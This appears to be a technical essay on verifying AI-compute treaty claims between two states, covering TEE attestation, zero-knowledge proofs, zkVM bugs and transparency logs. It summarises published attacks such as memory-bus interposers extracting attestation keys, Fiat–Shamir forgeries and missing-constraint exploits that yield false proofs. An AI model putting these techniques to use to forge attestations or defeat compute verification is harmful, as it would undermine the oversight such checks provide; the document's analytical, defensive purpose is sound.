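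Signature checks usually hash a long file and then verify a signature on the hash. They fail if someone can forge the signature or build a second file with the same hash as a signed one. V's ledger has an entry for hash collisions, A4, but it covers only the hash function in the protocol, which V helped to choose and can study, and not whatever function a manufacturer has built into a processor. If V had filed the chip under physical assumptions only, it would have gathered evidence about locks and guards, which would not reveal a weak signature check.

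### What a valid report leaves out

Even if every assumption in the chain holds, V learns only which software the chip loaded. Asad and colleagues point out that a chip will correctly report the measurement of a program with a backdoor in it. Suppose a programming error made the cards' firmware skip every tenth message. Every card would still produce a valid attestation, and P could send undeclared traffic in the skipped messages. V therefore has to read A2 as covering mistakes in the firmware as well as tampering with it.

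To judge the firmware, V needs its source code and a reason to believe that it compiles to the exact file on the cards. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends reproducible builds, which let anyone compile an identical file from the same source. A common alternative is to have a trusted service such as GitHub compile the code and sign the result, which adds an institutional assumption.

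The measurement may also omit something important. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits. The audit emphasised settings that could change how the software behaved without changing its measurement. She thinks such gaps may be the most likely way for attestation to fail, since an attacker who finds one does not need to break a hash function or open a chip. A measurement taken at startup may become outdated, because a compromised operating system can alter programs after they load.

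Nor does a report on one virtual machine reveal what else is running on the same hardware. Gloria Z estimates how much this could matter in a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second. If the operator diverts 1 percent of the capacity to undeclared work, the hidden rate is

$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.01 = 10^{17} \text{ FLOP per second}.$$

At that rate the operator would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in $10^7$ seconds, or about 116 days. This rough estimate assumes that the operator can use the hidden capacity efficiently. In the running example, P would also have to keep the hidden work inside individual servers or find a way around the network cards.

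### TEE.fail and the price of a physical attack

A server processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips and encrypts what it sends to them. Current server TEEs encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who places a device called an interposer between the processor and the memory can look for repeated ciphertexts and infer secrets from them without breaking the cipher.

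The WireTap attack extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX using a passive interposer that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The Battering RAM attack, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, reached protected memory on Intel and AMD servers using a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* notes that both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

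*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory used with the newest server TEEs. They released the work in October 2025 and presented a poster on it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 using second-hand marketplaces. State P could have afforded either, but the lower price still matters to V as a lesson about evidence. Companies that relied on TEEs had argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and carefully controlled laboratories, and *TEE.fail* disproved this.

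The Intel machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked had the attestation status "UpToDate", meaning that they had passed Intel's own checks as fully trusted. The researchers extracted the certification key and could then sign reports for unprotected software. The processor's version of A1 in the ledger was still true, because Intel had certified a genuine chip, but its version of A2 was false, because the researchers had read the chip's protected memory. A remote user would have seen a valid certificate, a valid signature and a current version number.

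The stolen key also compromised another company's product. NVIDIA's AI chips have their own attestation but rely on a protected virtual machine on the main processor as an anchor. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running workloads outside any TEE. A single root may support several products, so V would have to include Intel's assumptions in its ledger even for a claim about NVIDIA chips.

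AMD's newest processors can hide ciphertext from the host's software, which blocks an earlier type of attack. Despite this protection, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine by reading from the memory connection itself. They needed physical access and control of the host's operating system, and P would have both because it administers its own servers.

### The prover owns the building

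Neither vendor disputed the result. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack worked and says that AMD plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the position the company stated after WireTap and Battering RAM, which is that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel had published those limits in 2021.

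For an ordinary cloud customer, this is a defensible place to stop. The company that runs the host software usually also owns the hardware. According to Asad and colleagues, the customer distrusts the company as the software's operator but trusts it as the hardware's owner. A cloud provider would risk its business by fitting interposers to its customers' servers, so the customer may reasonably decide that the provider won't do this.

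V cannot make the same assumption about P, which owns the building, employs the technicians and may want to cheat. Doing so would mean trusting P not to attack equipment that V requires because it does not trust P. Inspecting the servers afterwards may not help, since KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM can leave no trace. Gloria Z considers extracting keys this way relatively easy for a state trying to evade a treaty.

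The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to guard against. That overstates what Intel and AMD promised, but it describes how many people use their products. Chuang and colleagues found applications that had adopted TEEs specifically to avoid trusting whoever operated the machine. V therefore needs to compare its own list of attackers with the vendor's before relying on a TEE.

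Researchers also reported attacks in 2026 that needed no physical access. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) describes a flaw that could undermine the integrity of protected virtual machines on five generations of AMD processors. AMD rated the flaw low severity and told SecurityWeek that server patches had been available since July 2025. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious host read and write protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. They reported a 100 percent success rate, according to Tom's Hardware.

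With flaws like these, V can require P to run patched firmware, if the chip reports its version truthfully. After Shen and Qin's attack, V can't rely on first-generation chips to do so. Vendors also don't promise to protect against some software attacks. TDXRay observes protected virtual machines on Intel processors from the host's own software. AMD reviewed the research for its own products and concluded, in AMD's *TDXRay*, that the techniques belonged to known categories that its threat model excludes. If someone other than P runs the host, such leaks mainly threaten P's confidentiality. They also threaten soundness if they expose a key that V relies on.

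### Newer chips and lists of approved machines

Newer hardware offers partial protection. Intel recommends a memory-integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, against attacks like Battering RAM, which make two addresses point to the same place in memory. Intel does not claim that this mode prevents an attacker from reading repeated ciphertext, the method TEE.fail uses. AMD's firmware now checks for duplicate addresses at startup and includes the result in its attestation. However, Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM can evade such a check by creating the duplicates after startup.

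Preventing TEE.fail would require encrypting memory differently. Intel's discontinued consumer version of SGX varied its encryption with every write, but it protected far less memory than a server needs. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. Sakurai is promoting an alternative, but Chuang and colleagues also expect this type of attack to remain viable for the foreseeable future, because Intel told them that an update could not change the encryption on existing processors.

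The usual remedy is to establish where a machine is and who guards it. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users now check that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only specific processors from an approved list. Sakurai's tool does this with each chip's unique identifier. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the identifier, and the verifier checks that the attestation contains the same one. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel's TEEs.

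An approved list replaces part of A2 with assumptions about organisations and buildings:

$$A_2 \;\longrightarrow\; A_2^{\text{remote}} \wedge G \wedge L \wedge K.$$

Here $A_2^{\text{remote}}$ means nobody can extract or alter the contents of protected memory without touching the machine. $G$ means guards keep attackers away from the hardware, $L$ means the list includes only machines under guard, and $K$ means nobody has stolen the key that signs it. V no longer has to believe that a chip can withstand an interposer, but it now has three more single points of failure, two of which depend on people.

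Who signs the list matters more than the technology. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's proposed format for certificates that bind a particular machine to a named owner. AMD has a related feature for cloud companies. If P is the owner, such a certificate proves to V that P controls the machine, and P's control is the problem V started with. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines and leaves the organisation to protect those machines.

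An approved list would still limit P's options. A certification key stolen from a machine that isn't on the list would not work, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that machine's chip identifier. P would have to attack a machine on the list, and V could concentrate its inspectors on those machines.

Proof of Cloud, a scheme that Sakurai compares with his own, is closer to what two rival states would need. Several organisations maintain a signed, append-only registry that matches chips to locations. They can send members to witness a machine in person, and adding a machine to the registry requires a majority vote. V would have to trust that most of the voters are honest and independent of P, and that nobody opened or moved the machine after the visit. Ruling out later tampering would require seals or permanent monitoring, because an interposer fitted after the visit would leave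 the registry entry unchanged.

Other proposals tie the processor to a separate security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). The data centre's operator certifies the TPM's key. Sakurai objects that this also exposes the verifier to attacks on TPMs, at least one of which needed no physical access. The arrangement also relies on the operator to vouch for its own data centre.

### Can anyone audit the hardware?

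Gloria Z argues that the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware. An auditor can read a program's source code, compile it and compare the result with the measurement, and anyone who doubts the auditor can repeat the process. People who rely on a commercial processor have no comparable way to check it, because its design, supply chain and manufacture are closed to them. If a vendor admitted V's inspectors to the factory, everyone else would have to trust the inspectors. Without better auditing, attestation moves trust from the operator to the vendor, and Gloria Z doubts that states would accept vendors based in only one country.

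Baker and colleagues share this concern and list untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for security features built into AI chips. They identify scanning a finished chip to check that its layout matches a published design as an open research problem. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security components, and some commercial products contain them. Gloria Z says these projects made her more optimistic, although fabrication is still opaque.

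Even with an open design, V would have to trust whoever holds the keys. Anyone who had a copy of a chip's secret, or who could certify new keys, could sign a valid report without having the chip, and scanning the silicon would not reveal this. One possible remedy is a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's identity from tiny random differences in its manufacture, so the vendor does not have to create and install the secret. The vendor could still certify a false identity unless V had some way to confirm which chips exist. In her post, Gloria Z calls trust in the vendors' keys her biggest open question and lists it among the problems with no settled design.

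She nonetheless thinks that verifiers should use TEEs, mainly because companies already have commercial reasons to improve them. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built AI services around protected virtual machines so that users can check that the company cannot read their data. An auditor could use a similar process to check that a service applies its safety filters, without seeing anyone's conversations. Cryptographic proofs could provide similar evidence, but she notes that they slow AI models down by several orders of magnitude. She also points out that complex systems always have bugs, and thinks that years of testing and redesign can fix the flaws behind most known attacks.

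The weakness in this case is the assumption that commercial demand will produce hardware strong enough for a treaty. Gloria Z acknowledges that a company gains little from resisting extreme adversaries, and the response to TEE.fail supports that concern. Intel and AMD already had commercial customers for confidential computing, yet both kept physical attacks out of scope. Customers mostly responded by checking where their machines were, which is cheaper than new chips and enough for a customer who trusts the data centre. States that want hardware able to withstand attacks by its owner may have to pay for its development themselves, or rely on it less by using inspectable network taps or chips made by each side.

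## What does a succinct argument ask the verifier to trust?

A verifier can accept a succinct argument without trusting a chip maker. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, a design for auditing banks' lending models, prefer proofs to TEEs because, they write, a proof's soundness rests on a mathematical assumption, independent of any hardware vendor. But their proofs use public parameters from a ceremony whose participants had to destroy secrets, and relying on them to have done so is an institutional assumption. In the running example, the succinct argument puts A4, A5, A6 and A10 on the ledger, and some proof systems would add more.

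### From the claim to an accepted proof

The designers start by writing the computation as constraints, which are equations over a finite field, a number system where arithmetic is exact and wraps around. One step of the running total becomes

$$F(t) - F(t-1) - F_{\text{step}} = 0.$$

In the general form given in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a circuit $C$ takes a public input $x$ and a private witness $w$, and the prover claims to know a $w$ for which $C(x,w)=0$. In the example, $x$ includes the logged Merkle roots and the cap, while $w$ includes the weights and the private specification. V must trust that only an honest computation can satisfy the circuit's equations (A6). If one equation is missing, P may be able to insert a false value that satisfies all the others. A zkVM's constraints describe a processor's instructions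 rather than one program, so V must also trust that the checking program is correct and that the compiler translated it faithfully.

To commit to its values, P then writes every intermediate result in a table, treats each column as points on a polynomial, and extends the column by computing many more points. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at most of these points, so V can detect a false column by checking a few of them. P publishes a Merkle root of the extended table, and V must trust that P cannot open the same position to two different values (A4).

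A4 covers more than one hash function in the example. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use SHA-256 for network traffic and Poseidon, a hash function designed to require little computation inside proofs, for the training values. SHA-256 dates from 2001 and Poseidon from 2019, so cryptographers have had much less time to attack Poseidon. V should give each function its own line in the ledger.

The random challenges come next, and they determine how the constraints are combined and which places P must open. V would send them in a live exchange, but to produce a file that anyone can check later, P derives them with the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the hashing step behind A5. According to eth-act, modern systems share this pattern of compiling an interactive proof using a polynomial commitment and Fiat–Shamir. This gives P an advantage it would not have in a live exchange, because it can respond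 to an unfavorable challenge by altering a value and hashing again, in private, as many times as its computing resources allow.

A5 has already failed for one kind of proof system. In 2025 the cryptographers Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false results in a standard protocol, whichever hash function it uses. Their attack requires a specially built program that computes the same hash function. V can reduce the risk by fixing the program and letting P supply only data. But P's private specification is data that describes a computation, so V would also need to limit what the specification can express.

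Finally, V runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof. V must believe that the program performs every check (A10). V must also take the Merkle roots from its own copy of the frozen log, not from P.

### Setup ceremonies and wrapped proofs

Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, produces some of the shortest proofs in use. It relies on pairings, functions on elliptic curves that let the verifier check products of hidden numbers. Before it can be used, someone must generate public parameters from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those secrets can forge proofs. In a setup ceremony, many participants each mix in a secret and then delete it. The parameters are safe if at least one participant was honest.

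Groth16 also needs a knowledge assumption. In a simple version, V publishes two curve points, $G$ and $aG$, and keeps $a$ secret. Anyone can pick a number $r$ and compute the pair $(rG, r\,aG)$. The assumption is that nobody can produce such a pair without knowing $r$. Under this assumption, a prover who produces valid curve points must know a witness.

STARKs use only hash functions and need no secret setup, but their proofs are much larger than Groth16 proofs. Some developers therefore use Groth16 to prove that they have checked a valid STARK. The result is as small as any Groth16 proof but requires the assumptions of both systems.

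| | Groth16 | STARK | STARK wrapped in Groth16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | At least one honest participant in each phase | None | As for Groth16 |
| Hardness | Problems on elliptic curves | Hash collisions | Both |
| Less usual assumptions | A knowledge assumption | Random oracle, and sometimes a conjecture about codes | All of these |
| Large quantum computer | Breaks soundness | No known efficient attack | Breaks soundness |
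| Code V relies on | Circuit, verifier | zkVM circuit, verifier | Both circuits, including the one that checks the STARK |
| Typical proof size | A few hundred bytes | Hundreds of kilobytes | A few hundred bytes |

SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM from the company Succinct, shows what the setup line involves. L2BEAT, a site that tracks blockchain systems, reports that its Groth16 wrapper uses a ceremony in two phases. The first phase, which many circuits can share, had 54 contributions. The second, specific to this circuit, had 18 participants affiliated with eight organisations, one of them Succinct. A forger who learned the full secret of either phase could cheat, so V needs one honest participant in each:

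$$Z = (E_1 \vee \dots \vee E_{54}) \wedge (D_1 \vee \dots \vee D_{18}),$$

where $E_i$ and $D_j$ mean that a given contributor destroyed their secret. The formula has two cut sets, one with 54 members and one with 18. That looks very safe, but all eight organisations work in the blockchain industry, and V may doubt that their honesty is independent.

V could avoid the problem by contributing to both phases itself. It would then need to trust only its own secrets and software. But the second phase has to be repeated whenever the circuit changes, so V would have to take part again each time.

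V may not need the wrapper. Developers wrap proofs to make them cheap to verify on a blockchain, where every byte and operation costs money. A state can check a proof of a few hundred kilobytes on an ordinary computer. If it asks for the unwrapped STARK, it no longer has to rely on the setup, the knowledge assumption or elliptic curves.

### The Gentry–Wichs result

Cryptographers prefer to base proofs on falsifiable assumptions, which are those that can be written as a game in which an efficient referee can tell whether the attacker has won. The assumption that factoring is hard is falsifiable, because the referee can multiply two large primes, publish the product and check any factors the attacker returns. The knowledge assumption is not, because it concerns what the attacker knows, and no referee can check that from the attacker's output.

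*Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (Gentry and Wichs, 2011) shows that the usual method of proof, a black-box reduction, cannot establish the soundness of a succinct non-interactive argument for all of NP from any falsifiable assumption. NP is the class of claims that are easy to check given the right witness. A black-box reduction turns any successful cheating prover into an attack on the underlying assumption, using the prover only through its inputs and outputs. The result covers cheating provers that choose their false claim after seeing the public parameters, and it assumes that some true and false claims are hard to tell apart.

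Their argument starts with a cheat who has unlimited computing power and outputs a false claim with a convincing proof. The proof is too short to carry much information that would expose the cheat, so an efficient program can imitate the cheat by outputting a true claim with an honest proof, and the reduction cannot distinguish the two. If the reduction could break the assumption with the cheat's help, it could also do so with the imitation's. But the imitation is an efficient program, so the assumption would already be false.

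This explains why every column of the table contains a knowledge assumption or a random oracle, but it does not make succinct arguments insecure or rule out proof methods that are not black-box. V can avoid both assumptions by taking part in the proof. In 1992, Joe Kilian described a succinct argument that needs only a collision-resistant hash function, provided that the verifier sends its challenges live. But V could not convince a third state afterwards, because V and P could have staged the exchange together.

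### A conjecture hidden in the number of queries

Some STARKs also need an assumption that is easy to miss because it appears only in the security analysis. It concerns the extended table, which P encodes with an error-correcting code called a Reed–Solomon code. The code's rate $\rho$ is the original length divided by the extended length, so a rate of 1/8 means P made the table eight times as long. V tests whether the table is close to a valid codeword by opening random positions, called queries.

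Suppose that a cheating P's table differs from every codeword in at least a fraction $\theta$ of its positions. Each query misses the errors with probability at most $1-\theta$, so $s$ independent queries all miss them with probability at most

$$(1-\theta)^s.$$

The analysis has to justify a value for $\theta$. To save work, the protocol combines many columns into one using random weights and tests only the combination. Several bad columns might cancel out and produce a good combination. A proximity gap theorem shows that this rarely happens, because either all the combinations are close to the code or almost none are. Mathematicians have proved such gaps only up to a certain distance. The proximity conjecture was that they hold almost up to capacity, the largest distance that could make sense.

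The Ethereum Foundation's *soundcalc*, a program that calculates the soundness of such systems, gives the limits for the two proven regimes. For a rate of 1/8 and 40 queries, the three possible beliefs lead to very different results:

| Regime | Limit on $\theta$ | Bits from 40 queries | Queries for 120 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding (proven) | $(1-\rho)/2 \approx 0.44$ | 33 | 145 |
| Johnson bound (proven) | $1-\sqrt{\rho} \approx 0.65$ | 60 | 80 |
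| Capacity (conjectured) | $1-\rho \approx 0.88$ | 120 | 40 |

A proof has $b$ bits of security if its error probability is $2^{-b}$. At capacity each query contributes three bits, so 40 queries give an error of $(1/8)^{40} = 2^{-120}$. Under the Johnson bound the base is $\sqrt{1/8}$, so each query contributes 1.5 bits. These figures leave out other terms, such as errors that depend on field size.

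The difference matters because P can retry in private. Suppose P has a data centre like the one in Gloria Z's estimate, which performs $10^{19}$ operations per second, and each attempt takes 10,000 operations. P could make the $2^{60}$ attempts needed to break 60-bit security in about 20 minutes, but the $2^{120}$ needed to break 120-bit security would take about 40 trillion years. However, 60 bits is only the strength that mathematicians can prove, and nobody has shown that an attack needing so few attempts exists.

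V could not discover the conjecture by running the verifier. According to the soundcalc documentation, $\theta$ is not an input to the prover's or verifier's code. The same proof passes the same checks whether its designers rated it at 120 or 60 bits, so V has to ask which regime they used.

### What happened to the conjecture

Three preprints that appeared within ten days in late 2025 showed that the strongest conjecture is false. Diamond and Gruen (2025), in *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words*, built a sequence of codes that violates it. The conjecture might still hold at a fixed rate such as 1/8, because the rates in their sequence shrink towards zero, and Diamond and Gruen suggest revising it to exclude such shrinking rates. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved three related conjectures behind widely used proof systems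 and proposed weaker replacements. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), four of whom had helped to propose the original conjecture, wrote the third preprint, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*.

*Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, April 2026) gives a counterexample that does not need shrinking rates, so excluding small rates seems unlikely to make the conjecture hold all the way to capacity. The counterexample applies very close to capacity, though, and leaves much of the range between there and the Johnson bound unresolved.

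Estimates of the practical damage differ. In *Proximity Gaps*, an explainer from the security firm zkSecurity, Mohnblatt (2025) calculated that moving to the nearest unrefuted parameters would enlarge proofs by at most 2 to 3 percent. In the example above, this would take about one extra query. In December, Fenzi and Sanso (2025) described stronger attacks on systems that build their codes from small finite fields, as some do in practice. Later that month, Kadianakis (2025) wrote in the Ethereum Foundation's *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that the 100 bits of security developers had advertised might be 80.

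Designers can avoid relying on the conjecture by using only parameters with proven security. Mohnblatt estimates that this roughly doubles proof size and verification time but barely affects the prover, which is consistent with the increase from 40 queries to 80. The Ethereum Foundation, which wants to use zkVMs to check every block of its blockchain, has chosen to require proven security. Kadianakis sets targets of 100 bits of provable security with proofs no larger than 600 kibibytes by the end of May 2026, and 128 bits with proofs no larger than 300 kibibytes by the end of the year. Teams were to enter their parameters and circuits in soundcalc so that everyone used the same method.

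Some zkVM teams have made the change. *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension* (Sun, 2026) reports that OpenVM moved to 100 bits of provable security in version 1.5.0. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* claims that SP1 Hypercube no longer relies on proximity conjectures, and L2BEAT, using soundcalc, lists it at 98 proven bits. Soundcalc analyses hash-based systems, so this figure does not cover the Groth16 wrapper.

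Reaching 128 bits is harder. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) acknowledged in August that deployed systems fully meet this target only if the conjectures hold. It announced a public contest in which participants use AI agents to raise the proven bound for one coding problem, and the proof-checking program Lean verifies each submission. Progress may be slow, because Crites and Stewart showed that a sufficiently strong result on their revised conjectures would also settle long-standing open questions about decoding Reed–Solomon codes.

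State V can choose proven parameters more easily than a blockchain can, because it can tolerate a proof twice as large. If it accepts conjectured parameters, the conjecture becomes another single point of failure, and the ledger entry for it should expire whenever a relevant paper appears.

### Missing constraints

A proof system with 128 bits of proven security gives no assurance if its circuit accepts a false computation. A 2024 survey of such bugs by Stefanos Chaliasos and co-authors found that missing constraints were a major cause. Researchers have continued to find such bugs in zkVMs.

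RISC Zero's zkVM had a missing constraint in 2025. NIST's *CVE-2025-52484 Detail* explains that the flaw affected every instruction that uses three registers, the processor's small storage slots. A malicious prover could make the machine use the value in one input register for both inputs. Suppose V's program raises an alarm when an instruction finds that the cap is less than the total. P could make the machine compare the total with itself. Since no number is less than itself, the alarm would stay off, and P would have a valid proof that it had obeyed the cap.

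The official record rates the bug's severity at 2.7 out of 10, or "low". But RISC Zero rated it critical and paid the researcher who reported it, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025). If V had reviewed only high-scoring entries, it would have missed a bug that could defeat its whole check.

LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes two vulnerabilities that together allowed a prover to generate false proofs.

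Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about the code, reduces this risk for the parts it covers. Sun reports that such a project checked all 45 of OpenVM's basic instructions against the official specification and found no circuit bugs. Five months later, Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, described a critical bug in one of OpenVM's libraries, outside the core proving system. The library checks pairings, which is expensive, so its authors used a shortcut. The prover supplies two values, $c$ and $u$, and the program tests

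$$f \cdot u = c^{\lambda},$$

where $f$ comes from the pairing calculation and $\lambda$ is a fixed exponent. The shortcut is sound only if $u$ belongs to a restricted set of numbers, and the code did not check this. A cheat could set $c=1$ and $u=1/f$, which turns the equation into $1=1$ for any false claim. Three comparisons with zero were enough to fix it.

P's proof would be exposed to this bug only if its program verified pairings. But the running example relies on the same technique, since P supplies the results of its rerun as hints. Every hint needs a constraint that rules out false values. Chaliasos and Pham found the OpenVM bug after more than nine hours of scanning with an AI auditing tool that their firm built. P could run a similar search and keep its findings secret.

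Chaliasos and Pham warn that the composition problem that affects merged ledgers also arises between a zkVM's own modules. For the same reason, the Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) asks developers to document how their components fit together and why the whole is secure. In *zkEVM Security Sprint* (2026), Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis explain that the assumptions linking components are often implicit. V would need this documentation to complete its own ledger.

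A6 also matters for availability. Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore (2026), in *Introducing zkvmBlast*, ran the same programs through several zkVMs and compared the results with a trusted simulator. They found seven bugs that made a zkVM misexecute a program or fail to prove a valid one. One bug involved a register that always holds zero. If a valid program tries to write 10 there, the processor should discard the value. Two zkVMs computed the 10 in one part of the circuit and required a zero in another, so no proof could satisfy both constraints. If State P's honest run triggered such a bug, V would see only that P had failed to produce a proof.

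Formal verification usually doesn't prove that every correct execution can satisfy the constraints. Chaliasos and colleagues note that a typical theorem shows only the converse, that satisfying the constraints implies a correct execution. The team that verified the core of SP1 Hypercube left out the first property, and a bug that blocked proofs of certain valid jump instructions went unnoticed.

### The floating-point gap

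Even a perfect circuit can describe the wrong arithmetic. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which round after most operations. BF16, a common format for training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a chip rounds every sum to BF16, then

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

Finite-field arithmetic gives 258 either way. Earlier systems for proving machine-learning computations therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. Their proofs cover the converted model, not the operations the chip performed.

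For some purposes the difference is harmless. Uddin and colleagues proved a statistic about a lending model that was within 0.00037 of the value from ordinary arithmetic, and a bank regulator could probably accept a difference that small. They also found that a simple circuit for adding up results overflowed on more than a few thousand rows.

Training leaves less room for numerical error, because changing even the last digit of one value produces a completely different Merkle root. The roots from a fixed-point proof would not match those P's chips logged. V could allow a margin of error instead, but P might then use the margin at every step to pull the weights towards values it had computed elsewhere.

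Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the chip's own arithmetic. Their zkVM would have precompiles (dedicated circuits for common operations) that work directly on BF16 and the more precise FP32 format. BF16 has only 65,536 possible bit patterns, so a lookup table can hold the correct output of an activation function for every input. For matrix multiplication, the precompile has to reproduce each rounding and the order of the additions.

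V must then believe that the precompiles match the chips exactly. If they are too strict, an honest P cannot prove its run, and if they are too loose, P regains some room to cheat. Rounding and ordering depend on the chip's design, so the proof again depends on information about hardware. V can at least test a manufacturer's description on its own chips, which it cannot do with a promise about how the manufacturer guards its keys. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the system's scale as a target and have not yet measured it. Existing systems for proving machine learning handle models of up to about 13 billion parameters and use finite-field arithmetic, so they provide little evidence that A6 holds for a frontier training run.

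## What do logs and random beacons ask the verifier to trust?

Valid proofs about sampled steps give V little assurance if P could edit the record or predict which steps would be sampled. Lines A7 to A9 of the ledger cover these two risks, and the log also depends on the hash function in A4. Browsers already use transparency logs to police the certificates that identify websites, and blockchain applications draw values from public beacons, so V can compare some of its assumptions with past failures of these systems.

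### Two proofs on a tree of eight entries

A transparency log usually stores its entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry into a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, and repeats this until one root remains. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                    R8
           /                 \
        N1-4                 N5-8
       /    \               /    \
    N12      N34         N56      N78
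    / \      / \         / \      / \
  L1   L2  L3   L4     L5   L6  L7   L8
```

Suppose V holds the root $R_8$ and P shows it entry 3. An inclusion proof consists of the three hashes V needs to climb from that entry to the root: $L_4$, $N_{12}$ and $N_{5-8}$. V hashes the entry to get $L_3$ and computes

$$N_{34} = H(L_3, L_4), \qquad N_{1-4} = H(N_{12}, N_{34}), \qquad R_8 = H(N_{1-4}, N_{5-8}).$$

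If the result equals the root V already holds, entry 3 is in the log. The proof needs one hash per level, or about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries.

A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without changing. Suppose V saved the root when the log had six entries, $R_6 = H(N_{1-4}, N_{56})$. The operator now sends $N_{1-4}$, $N_{56}$ and $N_{78}$. V rebuilds the old root from the first two, then checks that

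$$R_8 = H\big(N_{1-4}, H(N_{56}, N_{78})\big).$$

If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, $N_{1-4}$ would be different, and no single value could produce both roots.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies such a log for website certificates so that anyone can audit both the companies that issue certificates and the logs themselves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a plain hash chain for P's record, which fixes the order of entries equally well but has no short proofs. To confirm that the final link commits to step 500, for example, V has to hash every link in between.

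### What the proofs leave to trust

Both proofs fail if someone can find hash collisions, which is assumption A4. They also depend on a signing key, because V accepts a root as the log's only if the operator signed it. In May 2020, attackers exploited a flaw in server-management software to reach the signing key of a log run by the certificate company DigiCert, and browsers stopped accepting that log's signatures on new entries. The ledger has no line for the operator's key. V can avoid relying on that key by keeping its own copy of every root and signing the last one itself, as in the running example. A third state that reads the log later would still depend on either the operator's key or V's.

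A dishonest operator can also show V and another state trees with different eighth entries. Each reader gets valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs, and neither can detect the split alone. Witnesses prevent this by remembering the last root they saw, demanding a consistency proof for each new one, and countersigning only if it passes. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses and readers require $q$ countersignatures. Two conflicting roots need $2q$ countersignatures between them, and an honest witness supplies only one, so the operator needs at least

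$$f = 2q - n$$

dishonest witnesses. With nine witnesses and a quorum of six, the operator must corrupt three. Raising the quorum to eight increases that to seven, but then any two witnesses can block the log by going offline. A7 should therefore state $n$, $q$ and the number of dishonest witnesses V can tolerate, since "enough" depends on all three.

Certificate Transparency has operated without this safeguard. Browsers instead ask for promises from logs with different operators and rely on outsiders to compare what they see. According to the IETF's 2021 draft of the standard, anyone holding a log's signed promise can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log cannot supply one, the promise is evidence against it. Witness networks are newer. Sigsum, a log for software signatures, lets each user choose which witnesses to accept and how many must countersign. Most existing witnesses come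 from the open-source security community, which has little experience of pressure from a state that wants two of its logs to disagree. P and V would probably appoint their own witnesses and some from states that neither controls.

An honestly run log can still contain false entries. In 2015 Google found certificates in the public logs that a Symantec subsidiary had issued for Google's domain without Google's request. The logs had recorded these certificates correctly, and Google noticed the problem only because it knew which certificates it had ordered. V doesn't know what P's intermediate values should be, so it still needs the zkVM and the network cards.

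### Keeping the data behind the hashes

P must keep the data behind its hashes, which becomes expensive if V can sample from the whole run. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the weights from every step of a million-step run would fill 810 petabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures.

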